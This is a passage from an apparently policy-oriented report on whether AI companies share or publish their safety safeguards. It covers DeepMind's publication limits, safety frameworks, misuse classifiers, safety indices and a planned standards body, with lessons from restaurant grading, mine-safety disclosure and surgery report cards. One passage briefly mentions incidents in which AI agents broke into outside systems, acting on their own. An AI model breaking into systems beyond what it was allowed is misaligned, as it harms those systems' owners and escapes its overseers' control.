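Google DeepMind is the clearest reported case of commercial secrecy. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report, which cited seven current and former scientists, that the company had made it harder to publish research. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who couldn't imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models.

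Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, which fits the worry about reputation, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. They said it had held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models too. That is harder to explain as an attempt to beat a rival, although DeepMind may have wanted to avoid provoking OpenAI into publishing similar research about Google's models.

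DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. The reported rules cover generative AI research in general, so they don't show how the company treats papers on safeguards. DeepMind may not be unusual. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes AI companies in general as withholding research they might once have shared.

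DeepMind may have lost some of its researchers because of its secrecy. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical staff through public information. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, that number had fallen to about two. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules, which may have made the company less attractive to people who wanted to do open research.

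But the figures for the decline start almost two years before the Financial Times described the rules, and current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures. Rivals were offering a lot of cash or valuable shares, morale was low, and DeepMind had shifted from open-ended science towards commercial products. The figures are a reason to take the cost of secrecy seriously, but they can't show how large it is.

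### Crash data in the car industry

Companies that build self-driving cars face a similar choice about what to share. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 people from 12 organisations in 2023 about records of crashes and near-crashes. All 12 saw benefits in sharing. One said it was wasteful that so many autonomous cars drove around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. Yet companies rarely share more than the law requires.

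The interviewees' main worry was that the data would reveal how their companies worked. One engineer explained that a serious collision with a cyclist often leaves a person lying on the road, so his team used that as a sign of such a collision. Anyone who saw how the team had selected its data could learn the trick. Crash data can also reveal how a company designs its sensors and software, where its cars fail, and who might be legally responsible.

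Crash records are more like a classifier's training examples, at level five, than a general description of a safeguard. A rival could learn from those examples what the company considers harmful, which unusual cases it has thought of, and where earlier versions went wrong. A company could therefore have good commercial reasons to keep the examples private, but much weaker reasons to hide the general description.

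Interviewees described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. One called data "the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution would be the first to reach the market. One employer had built an in-house team of 600 to 700 people to label data, partly for safety and quality. Companies that have spent that much are unlikely to publish the results.

The study also lends some support to the idea that companies give one reason to hide another. People often cite privacy as an obstacle to sharing street images, but most interviewees' companies already blurred faces, and some used stronger protections. Sandhaus and colleagues concluded that privacy might be just a distraction or an "excuse". This is their interpretation of what employees said, and it concerns privacy rather than security, but it is a reason to watch for AI companies using security in the same way.

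The sample was small and Western, and the researchers found participants through personal contacts, which may have favoured people who were more willing to talk. They interviewed employees but didn't observe their work directly. The interviews are good evidence of what these employees believed about competition, but the researchers didn't test whether the employees' companies would have lost business by sharing data.

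Self-driving car companies are probably more tempted than chatbot companies to keep their safety work secret. A car company can't sell rides until it convinces regulators and passengers that its cars are safe, so better safety gets it to market sooner. A chatbot company can usually release a model even if its filter is mediocre.

### What companies give away

Companies sometimes give safety technology to competitors. Sandhaus and colleagues note that Volvo let other carmakers use its patent on the modern seat belt for free. OpenAI, Meta and Google have released AI safety classifiers with downloadable weights (gpt-oss-safeguard, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma), and Anthropic has published the method behind its Constitutional Classifiers.

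These examples show that companies don't treat all safety work as a trade secret, but they may have reasons besides generosity for sharing it. Swire's point about standards applies here, since a company may benefit if other developers build their products around its tools. A free classifier can also make the company's open models easier for businesses to adopt. And a company can choose to release a tool that reveals little about its own systems. Users of gpt-oss-safeguard supply their own rules, so OpenAI could release it without publishing the rules it applies to its own products.

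Anthropic's paper is the stronger counterexample, because a rival could use it to build the same kind of safeguard that protects Anthropic's main product. But Anthropic withheld the weights and training data, which would have saved a rival the most work.

Companies also share some information privately. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that AI companies support, announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The Forum's director listed its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The list does not include xAI or the Chinese developers.

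The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* includes jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards among the vulnerabilities that members can share with each other. A member that finds a jailbreak that may work on everyone's models can therefore warn the others without publishing it. This kind of sharing is commercially easy because a warning helps rivals without teaching them how to build a better product, and each member can expect warnings in return.

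A company gives up more of its advantage by sharing a good defence than by sharing a flaw. *On closed-door AI safety research* noted that the public description of the agreement didn't appear to include methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and that it was unclear how binding the agreement was. Sharing is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has since called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage it, which suggests that companies still hesitate. The agreement is evidence that rivals can cooperate on flaws, but not that they will share the designs of their defences.

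### The missing figure

None of this evidence includes an estimate of the sales a company lost by publishing a safeguard, and there may be no such estimate outside the companies. The safety-hoarding essay left the economic analysis to later work, Sandhaus and colleagues studied what employees believed, and the reports on DeepMind describe its rules and staffing.

Any sales lost through publishing would be difficult to measure from outside. Companies often describe their safeguards when they release a new model, so a change in sales could be due to the model, its price or a competitor's release around the same time. A company could learn more by asking former customers whether a rival's safeguards had influenced their decision to leave, and whether those safeguards had improved because of something the company had published.

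A rival's savings would be easier to estimate than the publisher's loss. A developer that had built one classifier from a published paper and designed another alone could report what it spent on each. The difference would give a rough idea of how much publication helps competitors, though the publisher could lose much less than that.

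## Has publication raised practice among AI companies?

When a rival copies a published safeguard, the company that published it may lose part of its lead, but the public gains if the rival would otherwise have used something worse. People who favour publication expect such copying to raise the industry's minimum standard of safety.

If they are right, more companies should adopt a practice after one company describes it, and sooner than they would have on their own. They should also keep to it when doing so becomes difficult, for instance when it delays a release. Publishing a document takes little effort, so a company's actions when a promise is hard to keep are better evidence than the promise. Even then, publication may not be the cause. Companies might add the same safeguard in the same year because a law required it, or because their models had all become dangerous in the same way.

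### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It committed Anthropic to pause if the safeguards a model needed weren't ready. Anthropic hoped rivals would adopt similar policies, starting a "race to the top" on safety.

Two rivals soon published frameworks of their own. Then, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, shows which of the nine companies it grades still had no full framework by 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

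| Company | First framework | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | No deadline |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | A month after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Days before the Seoul summit |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | February 2025 | The Seoul deadline |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August | The Seoul deadline |
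| Mistral, Z.ai | No full framework by June 2026 | Both signed at Seoul (Z.ai as Zhipu) |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | None by June 2026 | Neither signed at Seoul |

The practice of publishing safety frameworks has spread from one company in 2023 to the 12 that Bengio and colleagues counted as publishing or updating one in 2025. Adoption was slower than it could have been. Anthropic's policy had been available to copy for more than 16 months when Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs, all in the first ten days of February 2025, as the deadline arrived. xAI promised its final version within three months of its draft and took six.

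Anthropic's example may have raised practice indirectly, through governments. Before the Bletchley Park summit, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, including their approach to "responsible capability scaling", the government's term for policies like Anthropic's. In the Seoul promise, companies committed to similar policies, with thresholds for severe risk and a plan for what to do when a model reaches them. Without a working example, governments might have asked for something vaguer.

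There is also some direct evidence of borrowing. Google DeepMind's first framework acknowledged the wider discussion of responsible capability scaling, and most later frameworks have the same structure of capability thresholds and matching safeguards. But METR was promoting such policies from 2023, so a company could have taken the idea from METR without studying Anthropic's version.

Mistral and Z.ai both promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but more than a year after the deadline neither had published a full one. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, so the AI Office may have seen a framework that the public hasn't. Some of the published frameworks are also weak. The Future of Life Institute found that they sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides. For example, it couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind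 could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives.

### How biology and chemistry classifiers spread

Filters were already common when Anthropic published its Constitutional Classifiers. OpenAI had offered developers a moderation tool since 2022, and Meta had released Llama Guard in December 2023. In 2025 companies began adding stronger filters to their best models, aimed specifically at biological and chemical weapons:

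- January 2025: Anthropic published its paper on Constitutional Classifiers.
- April: OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models with a monitor for biological and chemical risks.
- May: Anthropic switched on its own classifiers for Claude Opus 4.
- July: OpenAI described a two-stage system for ChatGPT agent, in which a fast classifier picks out messages about biology and a stronger model judges them.
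- August: xAI described filters for biological and chemical weapons on Grok 4.
- January 2026: Anthropic published its own two-stage design.

The dates don't fit well with the idea that one company published and others followed. OpenAI's monitor appeared about eleven weeks after Anthropic's paper. That is long enough to borrow an idea but short for building and testing a system from scratch, so OpenAI had probably started earlier. OpenAI also put its monitor into a product before Anthropic did. OpenAI published the two-stage design first, so if either company borrowed that idea, it was probably Anthropic. Both may simply have wanted to avoid running an expensive check on every message.

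No company appears to have said publicly that it built its biology filter from Anthropic's paper. This isn't strong evidence that nobody did, since companies have little reason to credit competitors and product documents rarely cite research. But the timing has a simpler explanation. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could no longer rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons. Companies whose models improved at a similar pace would have reached that point at about the same time, whatever Anthropic published.

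The practice is also limited because a company that lets customers download a model can't make them keep a filter in front of it. Mistral, which releases its models this way, told Axios that businesses can add the controls their situation requires (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). An attacker can choose not to add any. So even if every closed model had an excellent classifier, the industry baseline for stopping misuse could stay low.

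### What the scores show

Several groups have tried to measure companies' practices as a whole. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies on subjects such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. In the summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers used 37 indicators, public documents and the companies' survey answers. Their average grades run from 0 to 4.3, where 4.0 is an A and anything below 0.7 is an F.

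The table compares the seven companies that appear in both the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that July, and the summer 2026 edition. The December grades come from the institute's summary of the 2026 results.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | C+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | C+ | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | C | 2.01 (C) |
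| Meta | 1.06 (D) | D | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 0.62 (F) | D | 0.88 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | D | 0.47 (F) |

Over the year, six of the seven scores rose and the average went from 1.40 to 1.47. In the second half of that year, only Meta's grade improved, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. Anthropic's lead over the average of the other six barely shrank, from 1.45 points in 2025 to 1.39 in 2026, though rivals should have been catching up if they were learning from it. The indicators differed between editions, so none of these small changes means much.

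The index also can't separate what companies do from what they publish. A company may get no credit for improving a filter without announcing it, and may score better by writing a longer document without changing its practices. Mistral objects that the method penalises companies that release their models openly. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

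The institute says it aims to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. He said few companies were interested at first, but more than half now answer it. Five of the nine responded in 2026. Disclosure has increased, but Tegmark didn't give an example of a safeguard that a company had improved because of the index.

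The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, avoids some of this ambiguity because it measures only disclosure. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, many of which cover subjects other than safeguards, such as training data and energy use. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers invited companies to submit their own reports and many disclosed information for the first time. It fell to about 41 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

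Part of the fall came from a revised set of indicators and a different group of companies, but it is still hard to see steady progress in these results. The 2024 edition suggests that companies will publish more when someone asks them specific questions and ranks the answers, while the 2025 edition suggests that the increase may not last.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments the companies had made to the Biden administration, starting in July 2023. They wrote a detailed scoring guide for each commitment and applied it to the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

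A company that scored zero here may have had good security but kept it private, perhaps for the same reason that others hide details of their classifiers. Outsiders can't distinguish this from poor security, and a commitment they can't check puts little pressure on a company to improve.

### Late and missing reports

AI companies promised the White House, among other things, that they would publish a report with every significant new model. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the model's safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* objected that nobody outside Google knew in those weeks whether it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Some people replied that the commitment didn't require the report to come out the same day as the model.

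OpenAI's explanation was that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model (one of the most capable models). The day after releasing it, the company published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which promised to keep publishing safety findings "with each frontier model release". OpenAI could keep that promise and still decide for itself which models counted as frontier.

Both cases show that a practice can weaken even after the leading companies have adopted it and told a government that they would continue it, though neither shows that safeguards got worse. A company under pressure to release a model can finish the report later, and competitors can see that it suffered little for the delay.

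### Promises that became expensive

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, told Transformer that companies would probably break their safety policies, at least in spirit, if their models became very dangerous within a few years, because they would run out of time to prepare the safeguards. Several companies have since changed their policies instead of breaking them. Open Philanthropy is a foundation that funds AI safety research, and it was also Transformer's main funder.

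In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version that dropped the promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. That promise had been the most demanding part of the practice Anthropic started two and a half years earlier. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By June, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and some of the four companies now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The institute's reviewers called this moving the goalposts and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

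Companies have still accepted some delays. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model at the end of September over safety concerns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that the company had postponed some releases and delayed training its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

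These delays are evidence that safety can outweigh speed at both companies. They are weak evidence that publication affects practice, because they followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, and a company that had never published a framework might have delayed too. The delays were also mainly a response to models acting on their own, so they are little evidence of whether companies would hold back a model because its filters against misuse were weak.

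### How openness can lower standards

Publication shows careless companies how much is possible, but it also shows careful ones how little their rivals do. Suppose four companies publish how long it takes an expert to get past their biology filters, and the times are 100, 40, 30 and 10 hours. The company at 10 hours might strengthen its filter, or the company at 100 might decide it can do less.

| Reaction | Strongest filter | Weakest filter |
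|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes anything | 100 hours | 10 hours |
| Everyone matches the best | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Everyone moves to the average | 45 hours | 45 hours |
| Everyone drops to the level of the weakest | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Moving to the average could make the public safer, even though it weakens the leader's filter. An attacker who can use any of the four models will choose the one with the weakest filter, and that filter now takes 45 hours to defeat instead of 10. But if the company with the strongest filter also has by far the most capable model, its filter protects capabilities that attackers can't get elsewhere. Cutting that filter's strength by more than half could then do more harm than the other companies' improvements prevent.

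Some frameworks explicitly allow a company to weaken its safeguards. In its April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In the example, the company at 100 hours could drop to 11 if it met the other conditions.

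A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if attackers can already get the same help from a rival, a strict filter drives customers away from the careful company and prevents little harm. The argument fails if attackers don't know about the rival's model or can't use it as easily. A company that is losing customers may also be too quick to decide that the risk is small. And if one company has weaker safeguards in biology and another in cybersecurity, each could cite the other's weakness as a reason to relax its own safeguards.

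A rival's publications affect how easily OpenAI can invoke this clause. Good test results make it hard for OpenAI to claim that the rival's safeguards aren't comparable, while poor results or an admitted gap in coverage give OpenAI the evidence it needs to make that claim. If the rival publishes nothing, OpenAI would have to test the safeguards itself or guess.

The clause may also show companies learning the wrong lesson from each other's documents. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's clause followed two months later. Each company could have thought of this alone, since the competitive worry is obvious, but the order is consistent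 with the clause having spread through publication.

### Other reasons for companies to converge

Regulation now best explains what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Australia also plans to require published frameworks, with a new regulator to enforce the rule, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). New frameworks will therefore be poor evidence that voluntary publication works. The early ones from OpenAI and Google DeepMind are better evidence because the companies published them before any law required it.

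However, California's SB 53 requires the kind of document that leading companies were already publishing. Lawmakers might have been less willing to require it if no company had shown that it could publish one and stay in business. Voluntary publication may therefore have raised industry standards more by giving legislators a model than by persuading rivals.

Governments have also applied pressure without passing laws. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026). Both restrictions ended within weeks. In September several companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to review the audits. *Recent Developments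 In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. If the signatories' practices become more alike over the next year, the accord may be one reason.

People also carry ideas between companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, had also worked at OpenAI. An engineer who has built a classifier remembers which approaches failed, and a published paper may leave those out. Outsiders can't easily see this exchange, so they can't tell how much of the similarity between companies' safeguards comes from papers and how much from new hires.

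The clearest case of one company following another came in September, when Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. No law yet required this, and the response came too soon for staff moves to explain it. The access that OpenAI granted in November was narrower than Anthropic's. A public commitment can put immediate pressure on a rival to say the same thing, but it puts less pressure on the rival to match the details, which fewer people read.

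### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning an organisation that could set a baseline directly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind originated the idea in July 2026, when he proposed that the United States create a body to test the most powerful models before release. He based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

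The companies first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. They provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

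According to 李's longer Chinese account of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how companies should carry out their existing promises, and certify auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself, which might duplicate the work of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also hadn't settled who could join.

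Existing promises have a weakness because each company decides what counts as a frontier model. This is partly why GPT-4.1 had no system card. A common definition would make such exceptions harder to claim, and certified auditors could check whether a company's safeguards met a shared minimum without publishing the designs.

SAFA did not seem close to doing any of this by early December. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still described a FINRA-style body as one of several ideas that policymakers and commentators had floated. Two days earlier, Amodei had called for binding law, including mandatory audits and government power to block a release, because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for shared limits, international agreement or regulation the same week. Companies would have less reason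 to ask for such measures if they thought published frameworks were enough to make their rivals conform.

### Whether the leaders would write rules for themselves

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, similarly called Amodei's later proposals for legislation "regulatory capture". He argued that compliance costs are largely fixed, so small companies can't absorb them as large ones can.

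The arithmetic partly supports him. An audit that cost $5 million a year would take less than 1% of revenue at a company with revenue of $600 million, but half at a start-up with $10 million. But a rule can exempt small companies, as SB 53 does from its main duties. SAFA's standards would also apply only to the most advanced models, and 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. In that case, SAFA's founders would bear most of the early costs. The danger would come later, if governments or large customers began to require companies that had no say in SAFA's standards to get its approval.

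Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that AI companies could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging", according to Fladgate. Infocom, a Greek technology site, reported that OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, thought companies didn't need an exemption. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposes shared standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

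The leaders could also set the rules too low, which matters more for safeguards against misuse. Three companies that write a standard together may choose one that all three already meet. Anthropic's recent lobbying gives critics some reason to worry. A draft bill that it privately shared with lawmakers would have overridden state laws on disclosure and incident reporting and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that after the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it.

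SAFA's choice of leaders could help or hurt its independence. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, was reportedly among its possible scientific advisers, although it wasn't clear whether the working group had approached everyone on its list. Barnes has long experience of testing these companies' models, but METR might need SAFA's certification, so she would have to stay out of that decision.

FINRA's example offers limited reassurance that SAFA would work. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress as well as its own rules, and that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Even with that supervision, Better Markets, a group they cite that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately. SAFA would start without a law to enforce or an agency supervising it. If a member fell below the standard,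 SAFA's strongest sanction might be to say so publicly. That might not deter companies, which have already weakened their published promises openly.

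## What happened when other industries had to publish safety information

A safety standard that nobody enforces works only if customers or investors punish companies that fall short. Governments have tried to encourage this in other industries by making businesses publish safety information, and researchers have measured how restaurants, mines and hospitals responded.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

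In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection, and the rule took effect in January 1998. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but restaurants weren't required to show customers the results.

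Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), combined records of every hygiene inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, the quarterly revenue of individual restaurants, and hospital admissions across California from 1995 to 1999. Compulsory display of the grades raised inspection scores by an estimated 5.3%. Before the grades were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene. Afterwards, compulsory display raised revenue by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and 0.7% at B-grade ones, and cut it by 1% at C-grade ones.

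Inspectors may have become more generous, so higher scores don't prove that kitchens were cleaner. After grading began, suspiciously many restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably overlooking a violation to help restaurants that had just missed an A. They therefore looked at hospital admissions, which inspectors don't control. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-related illnesses with other digestive disorders. In 1998 food-related admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% elsewhere in the state. Using a statistical model, they estimated that compulsory grades reduced food-related admissions by about 20%.

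This result became influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grades, and people cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates that later researchers identified.

### The salmonella outbreak

Those researchers, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, 2019), had accepted the Los Angeles result and wanted to build on it with a randomised trial in Seattle and the surrounding county. But they calculated that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much by chance that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. They then re-examined the Los Angeles result to find out why the effect had looked so clear.

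They extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories had to report by law. The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California, peaking around 1994. The main source appeared to be a single egg ranch. Cases in the region were already falling before Los Angeles introduced grades. Between 1994 and 1999, the reported salmonella rate fell from 25.2 to 11.8 per 100,000 people in Los Angeles, and from 24.8 to 11.0 in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. In 1998 alone, it fell twice as fast in Orange County as in Los Angeles. The outbreak had missed Northern California, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made the recovery look like an effect of the grades.

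Ho and colleagues checked this by running the original model on the other southern counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None of them had changed its grading policy, but the model estimated much the same effect there.

The model also had a technical flaw. The comparison that Jin and Leslie described amounts to

effect = (F₁ − F₂) − (D₁ − D₂)

where F is the change in food-related admissions after grading began, D is the change in admissions for other digestive disorders, 1 is Los Angeles and 2 is the comparison region. The changes are in logarithms, so −0.20 means a fall of about 18%. The original model let F and D differ in Los Angeles but assumed that they were the same in the comparison region. The table shows how much this matters when the comparison region is the rest of southern California.

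| | Original model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Food-related, Los Angeles | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Food-related, rest of southern California | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Other digestive, Los Angeles | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Other digestive, rest of southern California | −0.05 | +0.09 |
| Estimated effect of grades | −0.28 | +0.02 |

(Because of rounding, the last row doesn't exactly match the others.) In the comparison region, food-related admissions fell while the others rose, so the single figure of −0.05 fits neither group. The original model therefore estimates a fall of about 24%, even though the two regions had hardly differed.

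Correcting the flaw reduced the estimated effect by a third to a half when the comparison was all of California. The remaining effect became statistically insignificant when Ho and colleagues also counted campylobacter, another very common cause of food poisoning.

In a reply published under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that food-related admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but agreed that the difference from the rest of southern California was insignificant. They suggested that this might be because the grades had also improved hygiene in nearby counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the fall had begun in 1994. The supposed effect of grading also appeared across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998, when inspectors could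 have graded only some of the county's 20,000 or so restaurants. These dates fit the outbreak much better than they fit a spillover from grading.

The grades may still have prevented some illness. In a summary, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledge that the improved methods can't reliably detect even a substantial effect. They also didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The Los Angeles evidence therefore suggests that customers respond to a simple grade and that restaurants try to get a better one, but it doesn't show that fewer people got food poisoning.

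Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reported that 35% more New York restaurants earned A grades in the three years after grading began than in the three years before. Inspectors award those grades too, so the increase has the same weakness as the higher scores in Los Angeles.

### Mine-safety records in company reports

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about the financial industry. The section required mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety violations in their quarterly and annual filings. If an inspector found an imminent danger, most of them also had to announce it in a separate filing within four business days.

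The mine-safety regulator had published the same records on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection, so the law revealed almost nothing new and only made the information more prominent. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) measured the effect of prominence alone. They compared mines belonging to the 151 companies covered by the law with mines whose owners didn't file with the SEC, before and after the change.

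Violations per hour of inspection fell by 11% at the covered mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. These improvements came at the expense of labour productivity, which fell by about 0.9% at coal mines, the only mines where the researchers could measure it.

This is stronger evidence than the Los Angeles study. The two groups of mines had followed similar trends for ten years before the law. Violations that companies didn't have to report to investors did not increase, which suggests inspectors weren't downgrading serious violations to keep them out of the reports. Public anger over the disaster might still have affected SEC-registered owners more than others, but the two groups had responded alike to a 2006 safety law that also followed fatal accidents and applied to every mine.

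Investors appear to have been part of the reason. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% after companies announced an imminent danger, and mutual funds, especially those that promised socially responsible investment, reduced their holdings. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual-fund ownership fell more than twice as much when the warning appeared in an SEC filing as when it appeared only on the regulator's website. Christensen and colleagues suggest the reports also made it harder for managers to claim they hadn't known about unsafe conditions.

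*Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of restaurants in San Francisco, supports the point about prominence. When the review site Yelp began showing the city's hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. An explicit warning on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to get another.

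### Report cards for heart surgery

Publishing results can also do harm. Ho and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite, *Is More Information Better?*, which concluded that report cards on heart surgery had made society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients.

For example, a surgeon might operate on 100 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying and 20 sicker patients who each have a 15% risk. On average, four of the 120 die, a death rate of 3.3%. If she turns the sicker patients away, her published rate drops to 1%, even though her operations are no safer. If each of those 20 patients has a 25% risk of dying without surgery, turning them away leads to two more deaths on average. Report cards can adjust for how ill patients are, but a surgeon can still avoid patients she knows are riskier than the adjustment reflects.

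### When disclosure changes conduct

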